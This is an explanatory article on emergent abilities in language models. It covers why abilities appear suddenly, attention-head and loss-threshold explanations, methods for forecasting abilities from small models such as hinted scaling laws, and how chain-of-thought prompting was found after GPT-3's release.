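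When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they did not give valid answers. At 10%, some copies stayed near zero, while the rest scored 25% or more, which is at least as good as guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. Size had a similar effect. At 10%, copies of a model three times as large consistently did at least as well as guessing.

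The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions. The researchers checked it with a dip test, which measures how far a set of scores departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. The p-value was below 0.001, so a departure this large would be very unlikely if the copies formed one group. A threshold in the scoring can hide a split as well as create one. At 5%, the copies formed separate groups in loss but not in accuracy, because almost every copy's accuracy was near zero.

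However, most of the gap between the groups came from learning to answer in the right format. A copy that went from 0% to 25% had learned to produce valid answers, but did no better than guessing among the four options. The copies also shared nearly all of their original weights, so they don't count as 80 separate training runs. The experiment is good evidence that chance can determine whether a model relearns an answer format, but weaker evidence about how models acquire knowledge of law or virology.

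A third experiment trained small models from scratch to turn English statements into questions. To form a question from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model must move the main verb's "does" to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary instead will produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fit both rules, but other sentences in the data favoured one or the other.

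When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. The larger models were more consistent, but chance still determined which rule each one followed.

### What changes inside the model?

Transformers move information between tokens through components called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then draws information from them in proportion to those weights. Together, the weights form the head's attention pattern.

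Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for changes in attention patterns at the moment an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints (copies saved throughout training). They studied five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. Five of these 50 runs come from the original Pythia models, and *PolyPythias* (2025) added the other 45.

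In one test, models were given a string followed by the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the jump did not come from a scoring threshold.

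Baherwani and colleagues found similar jumps on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something in a sentence about John and Mary. In the last task, one attention head attended heavily to "John" just before the jump and mostly to "Mary", the correct answer, just after it. In the word-completion task, one head learned to attend to the previous token and another learned to find the token to copy.

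To test whether such patterns caused the improvement, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one just before it. They recorded each head's attention pattern in the later model, then inserted these patterns into the earlier model one head at a time to see which raised the probability of the correct token most. Inserting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads at once recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and inserting fewer had less effect. The earlier model could already use the information once its heads attended to the right positions.

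This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between patterns and abilities, but it only shows that attention was the missing part just before the jump. It doesn't establish whether the same procedure would work much earlier in training. Most of the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps, so the procedure makes an ability appear earlier by less than 1% of training. The inserted patterns also came from a model that had already solved that particular prompt.

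The researchers used one prompt for each task because performance on different prompts for the same task can jump at different times. A benchmark score averaged over thousands of questions could therefore rise smoothly even if the model abruptly learned to answer each one. If a model learns many small skills at different times, that could also explain why average loss falls so regularly.

### Why might useful attention patterns be hard to find?

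Researchers usually don't know in advance which attention pattern a model needs for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues created a task where they knew the pattern. The model saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each new bit depended on whether three particular earlier bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and the model wasn't told which three.

The loss stayed level for long stretches, then dropped suddenly each time the model learned the right positions for one output bit. When the researchers gave every head a bias towards the correct positions, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. The difficulty was finding the right bits, since combining them was easy.

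There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight. This may be why patterns that used about half the bits were the hardest for the models to learn, and patterns that used one bit or all of them were the easiest. With 32 bits, the models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps except on the simplest patterns.

Models with more attention heads did better on this task and on another in which each cell in a row changed according to its neighbours. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for useful patterns independently. If each head had a 5% chance of finding the right pattern in a given time, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 34% with 8 heads and 81% with 32. This would help explain why larger models learn such skills earlier and more reliably, though real heads train together and so are not fully independent.

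Researchers have also studied induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appears in a text and "A" appears again later, an induction head uses the earlier "A B" to help the model predict "B". *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Olsson and colleagues changed the design of their models to make these heads easier to form. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. Because the change applied throughout training, this is more direct evidence that such mechanisms affect when an ability appears.

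An ability can appear suddenly without a sudden change in any one head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads developed gradually but together produced a sharp improvement. The two findings are compatible, since some abilities may depend on one or two heads and others on many.

### Can a model simply have too few layers?

Some tasks may be impossible for a small model, however lucky its training run is. In the counting experiment, one-layer models were almost perfect on sequences of the lengths they were trained on, but every one failed on longer sequences, no matter how wide its layer was.

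Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, derives a minimum number of layers for what he calls the retrieval problem. A simple example is "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?" To answer, the model must follow the chain from c to b, from b to a, and from a to 3. If the chain has D steps, the model needs at least

log₃(2D)

layers. The proof makes two simplifying assumptions. A token can draw information from another only if they already share some information, and it then receives everything the other token holds. Under these assumptions, the number of links available at any one position can at most triple with each layer. Two layers are therefore enough for at most four steps, three layers for 13 and four layers for 40.

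Muşat considers this a very strong argument against the idea that emergent abilities are a mirage. It shows how a real limit could exist under any metric, but the minimum number of layers grows too slowly with chain length to explain much about large models. Twelve layers would allow chains of more than 265,000 steps. Muşat points out that real models may need many more layers than the minimum, but the proof does not establish how many.

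His training experiments support the idea that longer chains require deeper models. He trained models with one to eight layers to produce every link in a chain, and the later links needed more layers. When he trained another 64 models to produce only the last link, all of them, including the deepest, failed even on three-step chains. The models needed enough layers to do the task and easier intermediate goals to learn it.

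Ordinary text may provide these intermediate goals, because it contains both simple and complex chains of facts. Muşat found that existing large language models could solve chains of up to five equations almost perfectly, even when he asked for only the answer. The minimum also applies only when a model answers without writing out the links, because writing them out would let it go through its layers more than once.

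### Do abilities appear below a certain loss?

Models of the same size can differ greatly in how well they predict text, because developers train them on different amounts of data. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted task scores against pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested them at checkpoints throughout training.

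On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K's mathematical word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. All three models followed the same curve, so at a loss of 2.0, a smaller model did about as well as a larger one.

Scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so the curves had a bend there instead of a sudden leap. Scores that improve gradually as loss falls can still seem to jump when researchers plot them against model size, especially if they test only a few sizes. Du and colleagues also did 28 smaller training runs on up to 500 billion tokens, but none produced scores clearly above chance on these four benchmarks, so the evidence for the bend comes mainly from the three long runs.

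To check whether the scoring had produced the bend, Du and colleagues measured the probability that the models gave to the correct options on MMLU and C-Eval. That probability also started to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score had been improving before then, but it can improve just because a model becomes less overconfident. They calculate it by adding up the squared errors for all the options, so a lower score is better. On a four-option test with equally common answers, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, and one that gives every option a probability of 25% scores 0.75. The models they tested did no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

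Du and colleagues apply the same argument to Schaeffer and colleagues' Brier scores for LaMDA. By their reading, only the largest model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks in the published graph. That reading assumes Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options.

Learning the answer format probably doesn't fully explain the bend in MMLU scores. Du and colleagues' models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format. The researchers suggest that MMLU is harder because it requires broader knowledge, while RACE supplies a passage containing the information.

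A loss threshold would also help explain why abilities appear at different sizes in different model families. With a fixed amount of training data, Du and colleagues write the loss of a model with N parameters as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N₀ is a constant. If an ability appears below a loss of η, the model needs at least N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. When α is 0.1, making the gap between η and L∞ just 10% smaller raises the required size by a factor of 2.9. Modest differences in data could therefore move the threshold a long way.

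*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in small models that had to recall and continue number sequences. Larger models learned after fewer training examples, but most sizes began to improve at about the same loss. The smallest model was an exception on one measure.

Other results show that loss alone does not fully predict a model's abilities. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching perplexity but very different abilities after a change in the type of data. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the runs' training losses formed a single smooth cluster, but their losses on MMLU questions split into groups. Du and colleagues did not repeat their runs with many seeds, so they could not have seen such a split. Loss values from different training texts or tokenizers are not directly comparable, so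 a loss of 2.2 is not a universal threshold.

### Are these abilities all in-context learning?

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, usually from a few examples. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) gives the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A model that answers 12 has picked up the rule, which is to add the two numbers and then add one.

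Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that this ability accounts for many of the others that researchers had called emergent. According to Berti and colleagues, the study tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which a model can answer from memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words.

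This explanation may also hold for instruction-tuned models, even though they can do many tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues found that these were largely the same tasks that base models could do with examples, and concluded that instruction tuning probably lets a model use in-context learning without seeing examples. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) followed this up by comparing the two kinds of model, and Bonial and colleagues report that it found a significant correlation between their results. The correlation fits Lu and colleagues' explanation, but it would also appear if stronger base models simply became stronger instruction-tuned models.

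Even if Lu and colleagues are right, a model that succeeds only with examples still has the ability, and the jumps still need an explanation. They suggest that in-context learning improves with scale until it is good enough for a particular task. Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads suggests that part of in-context learning appears abruptly during training.

Berti and colleagues question whether Lu and colleagues' conclusion applies to newer models, citing OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. High scores alone don't show whether it does, because developers give these models much more post-training, which might strengthen the same mechanism. But Lu and colleagues' experiments cannot rule out other mechanisms in models they did not test.

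### From small models to large ones

The largest model in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments has 410 million parameters, and GPT-3 is more than 400 times as large. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that larger models and more complex abilities may behave differently. Copying a string may depend on a few attention heads, while debugging a program probably requires many skills, some of which a model could learn gradually.

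Chance may also matter more for some tasks than for others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that abilities generally appeared at similar stages across the *PolyPythias* runs, although some runs differed substantially. This is less variation than the split on addition might suggest. Some of the contrast may come from the tests, since averaging over many questions hides differences that show up on a single prompt.

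Berti and colleagues also describe a study in which Sun and Wang compared models from a public leaderboard, 1,186 on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. Sun and Wang found no sharp transition with size on any of the benchmarks. This fits the idea that averaging over many runs smooths out the jumps. But the models also differed in design and training data, so the same smooth curves could appear if each family had a sharp threshold at a different size.

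Training several large models that differ only in their random seeds would distinguish between these explanations, but this is too expensive. So when an ability first appears in a developer's largest model, the developer usually cannot tell whether another run of the next smaller model would have learned it too.

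## Can an ability be predicted from smaller models?

Before training a large model, developers usually train a series of small ones and extend the trend in their results. This works well for loss but often fails for accuracy on a particular task. If every small model scores zero, there is no trend to extend, so developers can't tell whether the large model will also score zero or solve most of the problems.

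In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

An ability is easier to forecast once small models can do part of the task. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the abilities behind those results had already appeared in the smaller models.

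### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual way around the problem uses loss, which can improve while accuracy stays at zero. Researchers first use the scaling law for loss to predict the large model's loss from its compute. They then put that loss into a second formula, which they have fitted to models whose loss and accuracy they know:

accuracy = σ(b − k · loss), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

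Here σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Researchers often measure the loss on correct answers or worked solutions to the task rather than on general text, which may have little to do with the task.

Errors can enter at both steps. In a 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues estimated the scaling law for loss several times independently, each time from 128 runs at sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed well near the data but diverged when extended to larger models, because the floor that the loss approaches varied greatly between estimates.

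The second step can magnify such errors, especially where accuracy is rising fastest. Suppose k is 20 and the predicted loss is too low by 0.05. A model that will score 50% then gets a forecast of 73%. On the flat part of the curve, the same error only raises a forecast from 1% to just under 3%.

The second step also needs some models that can do the task. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on Delphi, a series of models built for research on scaling. When they fitted both formulas to the small models alone, the forecast for the largest model was close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 percentage points. Adding eleven stronger models from other developers corrected the second formula, but errors in the predicted loss still made the longer forecasts inaccurate. A developer training the most capable model in the world would have no stronger models to add.

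### How often does accuracy follow a simple trend?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks, some from BIG-bench. They counted a task as predictable if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard.

The other 28 tasks failed in different ways. On some, models with lower loss did worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. On others, scores changed direction, improved very noisily, or showed no trend. On the rest, scores improved suddenly, in a way that fit a sigmoid better than a straight line.

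The trend on a task could also change with the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with a second study that used ten of the same tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, did not move consistently in one direction in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second. The studies differed in several ways, including the number of answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but none in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it. For another shared task, a version of the first study's testing software had wrong answers in its key.

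The relationship between loss and ability also depends on the text researchers use to measure loss. The first study included models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. Losses on different training texts are not comparable, so researchers have to measure both groups on the same text. When loss was measured on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which group looked better.

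The 39% figure therefore describes one set of models and tests and is not a general success rate for forecasting. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and say that better methods may make these trends more reliable. For now, a developer cannot assume that a trend from someone else's experiment will hold for a new model.

### Going straight from compute to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results by leaving out the loss. Their formula is

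−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

This has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for answers of several tokens, with compute in place of model size, so it can also produce accuracy that stays flat and then rises steeply. If a model's accuracy is 10% and α is 0.3, successive tenfold increases in compute would raise accuracy to 32%, 56% and then 75%, and using a hundredth of the original compute would lower it to 0.01%.

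The Apple researchers tested the formula on twelve benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, then forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K's mathematical word problems. In a separate comparison, two versions of the two-step method had average errors about three times as large as the direct formula's.

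These forecasts worked under favourable conditions. The researchers trained every model in the main experiment on 20 tokens per parameter, drawn from the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics. When they trained another series on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight tests well, but the models scored at chance on mathematics and programming. The formula's constants therefore apply only to a particular mixture of data.

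They also excluded any model that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. If every small model scores zero, this rule leaves no data to fit. Krajewski and colleagues found that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks.

Krajewski and colleagues' success is compatible with Lourie and colleagues' results, which cover a wider range of tasks and training data. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data and training method fixed and used only models that had begun to succeed at the tasks. A developer can do the same with its own models, but only for abilities that the small models already show.

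Even then, the formula forecasts a pretrained model's score, which post-training may change. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses thousands of public models to estimate how high scores can reach after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from older models held up well for newer ones. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the estimates, so a forecast based on compute alone would have become too low over time.

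### Giving small models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues designed their method for cases where the small models fail. They make the test easier by giving the models hints, measure how accuracy changes as the hints get stronger, and use the pattern to forecast accuracy without hints. The hint level, H, is 0 on the original test and rises as the models get more help.

The researchers tried three kinds of hint. Truncation shows the model the beginning of a worked solution, so at H = 0.4 it sees the first 40%. Masking hides words at random throughout the solution, leaving 40% of them visible at H = 0.4. The researchers removed the final answer from these solutions so that models could not copy it.

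Logit mixing combines a small model with a stronger one, called the teacher. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The method multiplies the teacher's logits by a number H and adds them to the small model's. At H = 0, the teacher has no effect, and at high values of H, it determines nearly every token.

With all three kinds of hint, accuracy rose smoothly as H increased, even in models that scored almost zero without help. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solved at most about 2% of GSM8K problems unaided. When masking hid half of the solution, every model with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7%.

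A stronger hint also had much the same effect as a larger model. This allowed the researchers to describe hints and scale with one formula:

accuracy(C, H) = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs has C = 20. For model families whose compute is unknown, C is the logarithm of the number of parameters. A is the highest accuracy the curve can approach, and L is the lowest. F is a floor that keeps the forecast flat until the rise begins. The three β values determine how quickly accuracy rises with scale and with hints, and where the rise starts.

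The important part is the sum β₁C + β₂H, in which a stronger hint can make up for less compute. Suppose that β₁ is 2, β₂ is 8 and β₃ is −46, and that accuracy can range from 0 to 100%. Raising H by 0.25 then has the same effect as ten times the compute, since each adds 2 to the sum. The formula gives these accuracies for three small models:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 | H = 1 |
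|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.005% | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.03% | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

On a test of a few hundred problems, all three models would probably score at or near zero without hints. The other columns show how accuracy depends on compute and on the hint level, which is enough to estimate the β values. To forecast the accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs, researchers set C to 23 and H to 0. The sum is 2 × 23 − 46 = 0, and σ(0) is 0.5, so the forecast is 50%.

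A useful hint has to help some failing models more than others, as a partial solution does when only the better models can complete it. Suppose instead that the evaluator gave the model the correct answer half the time and let it work alone otherwise. Every model that scores zero unaided would then score 50%, however close it was to solving the problems. The researchers proved that hints of this kind add no information to the original scores.

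### How accurate were the forecasts?

In their main test, van Adrichem and colleagues used twelve sizes of Delphi model, from 447 million to 25 billion parameters. They used logit mixing, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher, and included the worked solution in the teacher's input. They fitted their formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the 10²³ used to train the largest model. The forecast for the largest model was within 3 percentage points of its actual GSM8K score of 25.9%.

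A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. Including models with up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points. But when the researchers fitted the standard curve to just the three smallest models, the forecast was too high. Scores near zero constrain the curve so weakly that the choice of models can push the forecast in either direction.

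The researchers repeated the logit-mixing forecast with nine different sets of small models, and its average error was 3.3 points. That accuracy depended on averaging results across several random seeds for most model sizes. With only the original run at each size, the average error was 10.2 points.

They also tested masking and truncation on Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma 3 models, and averaged the two methods' forecasts. The averaged forecast missed by 3 points on the Qwen2.5 example, compared with 88 for the standard curve. Across all the model families and tests, including Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

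This is strong evidence that small models can contain useful information about an ability that doesn't appear in their ordinary scores. But some features of the experiments may make the method look more accurate than it is. The large models already existed, and although the researchers fitted the formula's constants to small models, they chose its shape after studying curves that included the large ones. On Delphi, long-range forecasts were much too low with masking alone and much too high with truncation alone, so averaging the two cancelled some of the error.

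The main comparisons also left out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, so they provide little evidence of how often the formula gives a false alarm by predicting an ability that doesn't appear. A developer deciding whether to prepare for a dangerous ability would need to know that rate.

The choice of hint can also matter. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% with truncation, even when they could see the whole solution except the answer, because they were too weak to use it. Logit mixing helped them more but requires a suitable teacher. For the Qwen and Gemma families, the teacher was a larger model from the same family, and it often wrote unnatural solutions that referred to the hint.

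### Fine-tuning small models to reveal a coming ability

Snell and colleagues also helped small models do better on a task, but by fine-tuning them on examples of it. They found that performance rose above chance in weaker models than it did with few-shot prompting, and in still weaker models when they fine-tuned on more examples.

They describe a model's score by its pretraining loss:

score = B + A · max(E − loss, 0)

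The score stays at B until the loss falls below a threshold E, then rises in a straight line. The threshold depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + c

After measuring the effect of different amounts of fine-tuning, the researchers set D to the number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. This gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

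They fitted these formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, then checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Forecasts on all four tests were within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. They then repeated the method with only the earlier checkpoints to see how far ahead it could forecast. On MMLU and GSM8K, it could forecast the start of improvement using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, it needed models trained with about half.

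Hints worked over a much longer range on GSM8K, where models with a thousandth of the target's compute were enough for a good forecast. The comparison is indirect because the studies used different models, and because Snell and colleagues forecast when improvement would begin, while van Adrichem and colleagues forecast how high the score would be.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16% of problems. They estimated that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this. Going from 70 to 325 billion parameters would lower the loss by only about 0.15, so an error of 0.1 in the loss could change the required model size considerably.

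They don't know why fine-tuning shifts the threshold. It may bring out an ability the model already has or speed up the learning of a new one. The method can work in either case as long as the shift is regular. However, they warn that fine-tuning on a single task may be less effective for abilities that combine many skills, such as working as an agent.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

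Another approach is to start training the large model and forecast where it will end up. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, do this by having a model read solutions written by a human expert or a stronger AI model. At each token, they record the model's predictions for the next one. A model that cannot solve a problem may still give a high probability to the right step once it has read the steps before it.

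They combined these measurements in 80 different ways, for example by checking how often the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses, and chose the combination that gave the best forecasts early in training. On ten multiple-choice tests, they used the first 80,000 steps of one 7-billion-parameter model's training to forecast its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and they did not test these accuracy forecasts on hard reasoning problems or across models of different sizes.

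*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a neural network called NeuNeu, trained on the histories of 144 other training runs to learn the many ways scores change. NeuNeu takes a new model's accuracy over the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens, and forecasts its accuracy for the rest of the run. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoid formulas, even though the formulas were given the true future loss.

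NeuNeu also estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts fairly well. It gives a range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and in the tests the range did so 77.6% of the time. Knowing that a forecast is uncertain can be as useful to a developer as the forecast itself. However, the tests covered only multiple-choice tasks.

About 90% of NeuNeu's advantage over the sigmoid formulas came from its flexible design and the accuracy history, and only 10% from the token probabilities. It therefore probably has much less useful information when accuracy has so far stayed at chance. Developers also cannot use it to predict an ability before training begins, because a fifth of the large model's training must be completed first.

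### A forecast needs a test

All of these methods forecast scores on existing tests. Hinted scaling laws need worked solutions, as does Patel and colleagues' method, and Snell and colleagues' method needs examples for fine-tuning. NeuNeu accurately forecast scores on 13 tasks left out of its training, but it still needed each new model's early scores on those tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect suitable tests to become harder to write as models improve, because each problem needs a solution that people can follow and verify.

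A developer therefore has to think of an ability before forecasting it. If OpenAI had used these methods before training GPT-3 but had written no arithmetic test, it might have forecast the model's reading scores accurately without learning whether the model would be able to add.

Each forecast also applies to a particular way of prompting the model. The Delphi forecasts, for example, are for prompts with five solved examples, so even a perfect forecast could miss an ability that the finished model shows under a different prompt.

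## Why were some abilities found only after release?

When OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, the model looked weak at multi-step problems. Its developers had mostly tested it by asking for the answer straight away. Over the next two years, users and researchers found that it could solve far more of these problems if it wrote out its working first, although the best-known accuracy figures for this improvement come from a later model.

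### The first reports came from users

By July 2020, people with early access to GPT-3 were posting their experiments on Twitter. AIhub, a website about AI research, collected some of them. One researcher asked the model what a person could do with various objects, hoping the answers might help robots. Another user generated horoscopes. In August, Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, gave GPT-3 two poems by Robert Burns and got a new one with good rhymes, though she warned that the model might have memorised some of Burns's work.

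In 2020, Zachary Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid both posted that GPT-3 did better at mathematics when they talked it through a problem in steps. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) credits them with the finding. KaryoKleptid, who used GPT-3 through the fantasy role-playing game AI Dungeon, also got it to try possible answers one after another and check each of them.

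These conversations left room for doubt because the person guiding the model might have supplied part of the reasoning. In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell tried to remove that guidance by adding a general sentence after the question, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", and letting GPT-3 continue alone. In one example, they defined f(x) as x × x and asked for f(f(3)). The model worked out that f(3) is 9 but then answered 27 instead of 81. The paper has a few more examples of step-by-step prompts but no accuracies, so readers could not tell how much the prompts helped.

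Reynolds and McDonell measured French-to-English translation with the BLEU metric, using what they believed was the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. In their tests, OpenAI's prompt without solved examples scored 18.7. A plainer prompt, with the French sentence after "French:" and an empty space after "English:", scored 33.3, which was also better than the 27.9 they got from OpenAI's format with ten solved examples.

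In many of the failures under OpenAI's prompt, GPT-3 had written another French sentence, or a row of blanks like those on a worksheet, instead of a translation. OpenAI had already shown that GPT-3 could translate, reporting a score of 38.3 with 64 solved examples. The new prompt showed that OpenAI had underestimated how well GPT-3 could translate without examples.

### Researchers measure the effect of written steps

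Nye, Andreassen and colleagues made the first careful measurements late in 2021, in *Show Your Work*, using a different model, built by Google with 137 billion parameters. They gave it four solved examples and asked it to evaluate a polynomial, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 when x is 1. It got 8.8% right when it answered directly and 20.1% when it used a scratchpad, with examples that showed the value of each term before the answer.

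They also asked the model to predict the output of short computer programs. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 26.5% when it wrote down the value of each variable after every line. The researchers nearly missed this improvement because their scoring program looked for a final value labelled "output", but the model kept using the label "v0" from earlier in the program. Under the original rule, its accuracy when writing down the values was roughly zero, so they changed the rule to accept "v0".

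Jason Wei, who also led the survey of emergent abilities, extended the idea to problems in ordinary English with Wang and other colleagues in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They wrote eight word problems with short worked solutions and put them in the prompt. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained examples that gave only the answers, the model answered 27. With worked solutions, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

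"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" first appeared in January 2022. In its 2023 revision, chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K's word problems from 17.9% to 56.9%, and LaMDA 137B's from 6.5% to 14.3%. The model labeled GPT-3 in the paper went from 15.6% to 46.9%, but it was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so its score does not describe the original GPT-3 of 2020.

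In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. Text-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that need several calculations, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

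Kojima and colleagues tested other sentences to check whether any extra text would work as well as "Let's think step by step". "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5% on MultiArith, slightly worse than adding nothing. Reynolds and McDonell's sentence about splitting a problem into steps scored 72.2%, almost as well as Kojima's. It had been in print for 15 months before anyone published a benchmark score for it.

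### How much of the ability did the 2020 model have?

Kojima and colleagues also tested the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which OpenAI still offered in April and May 2022. Their MultiArith results let readers separate what the 2020 model could do from what OpenAI's later training added.

| Prompt | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
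| Eight solved examples, answers only | 8.1% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 47.8% | 78.7% |
| Eight solved examples with steps | 44.3% | 36.8% | 93.0% |

Given eight short worked examples, the original GPT-3 solved 44.3% of the problems, more than five times as many as with eight answer-only examples. The answers are numbers, so lucky guesses cannot explain the gain. Eight examples are also unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic. The model therefore already had a substantial part of the ability when OpenAI released it.

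With the prompt "Let's think step by step", the original GPT-3 reached only 19.0%. Much of the rise from 17.7% to 78.7% therefore came from what OpenAI added later, though some people cite it as an ability hidden in GPT-3 since 2020.

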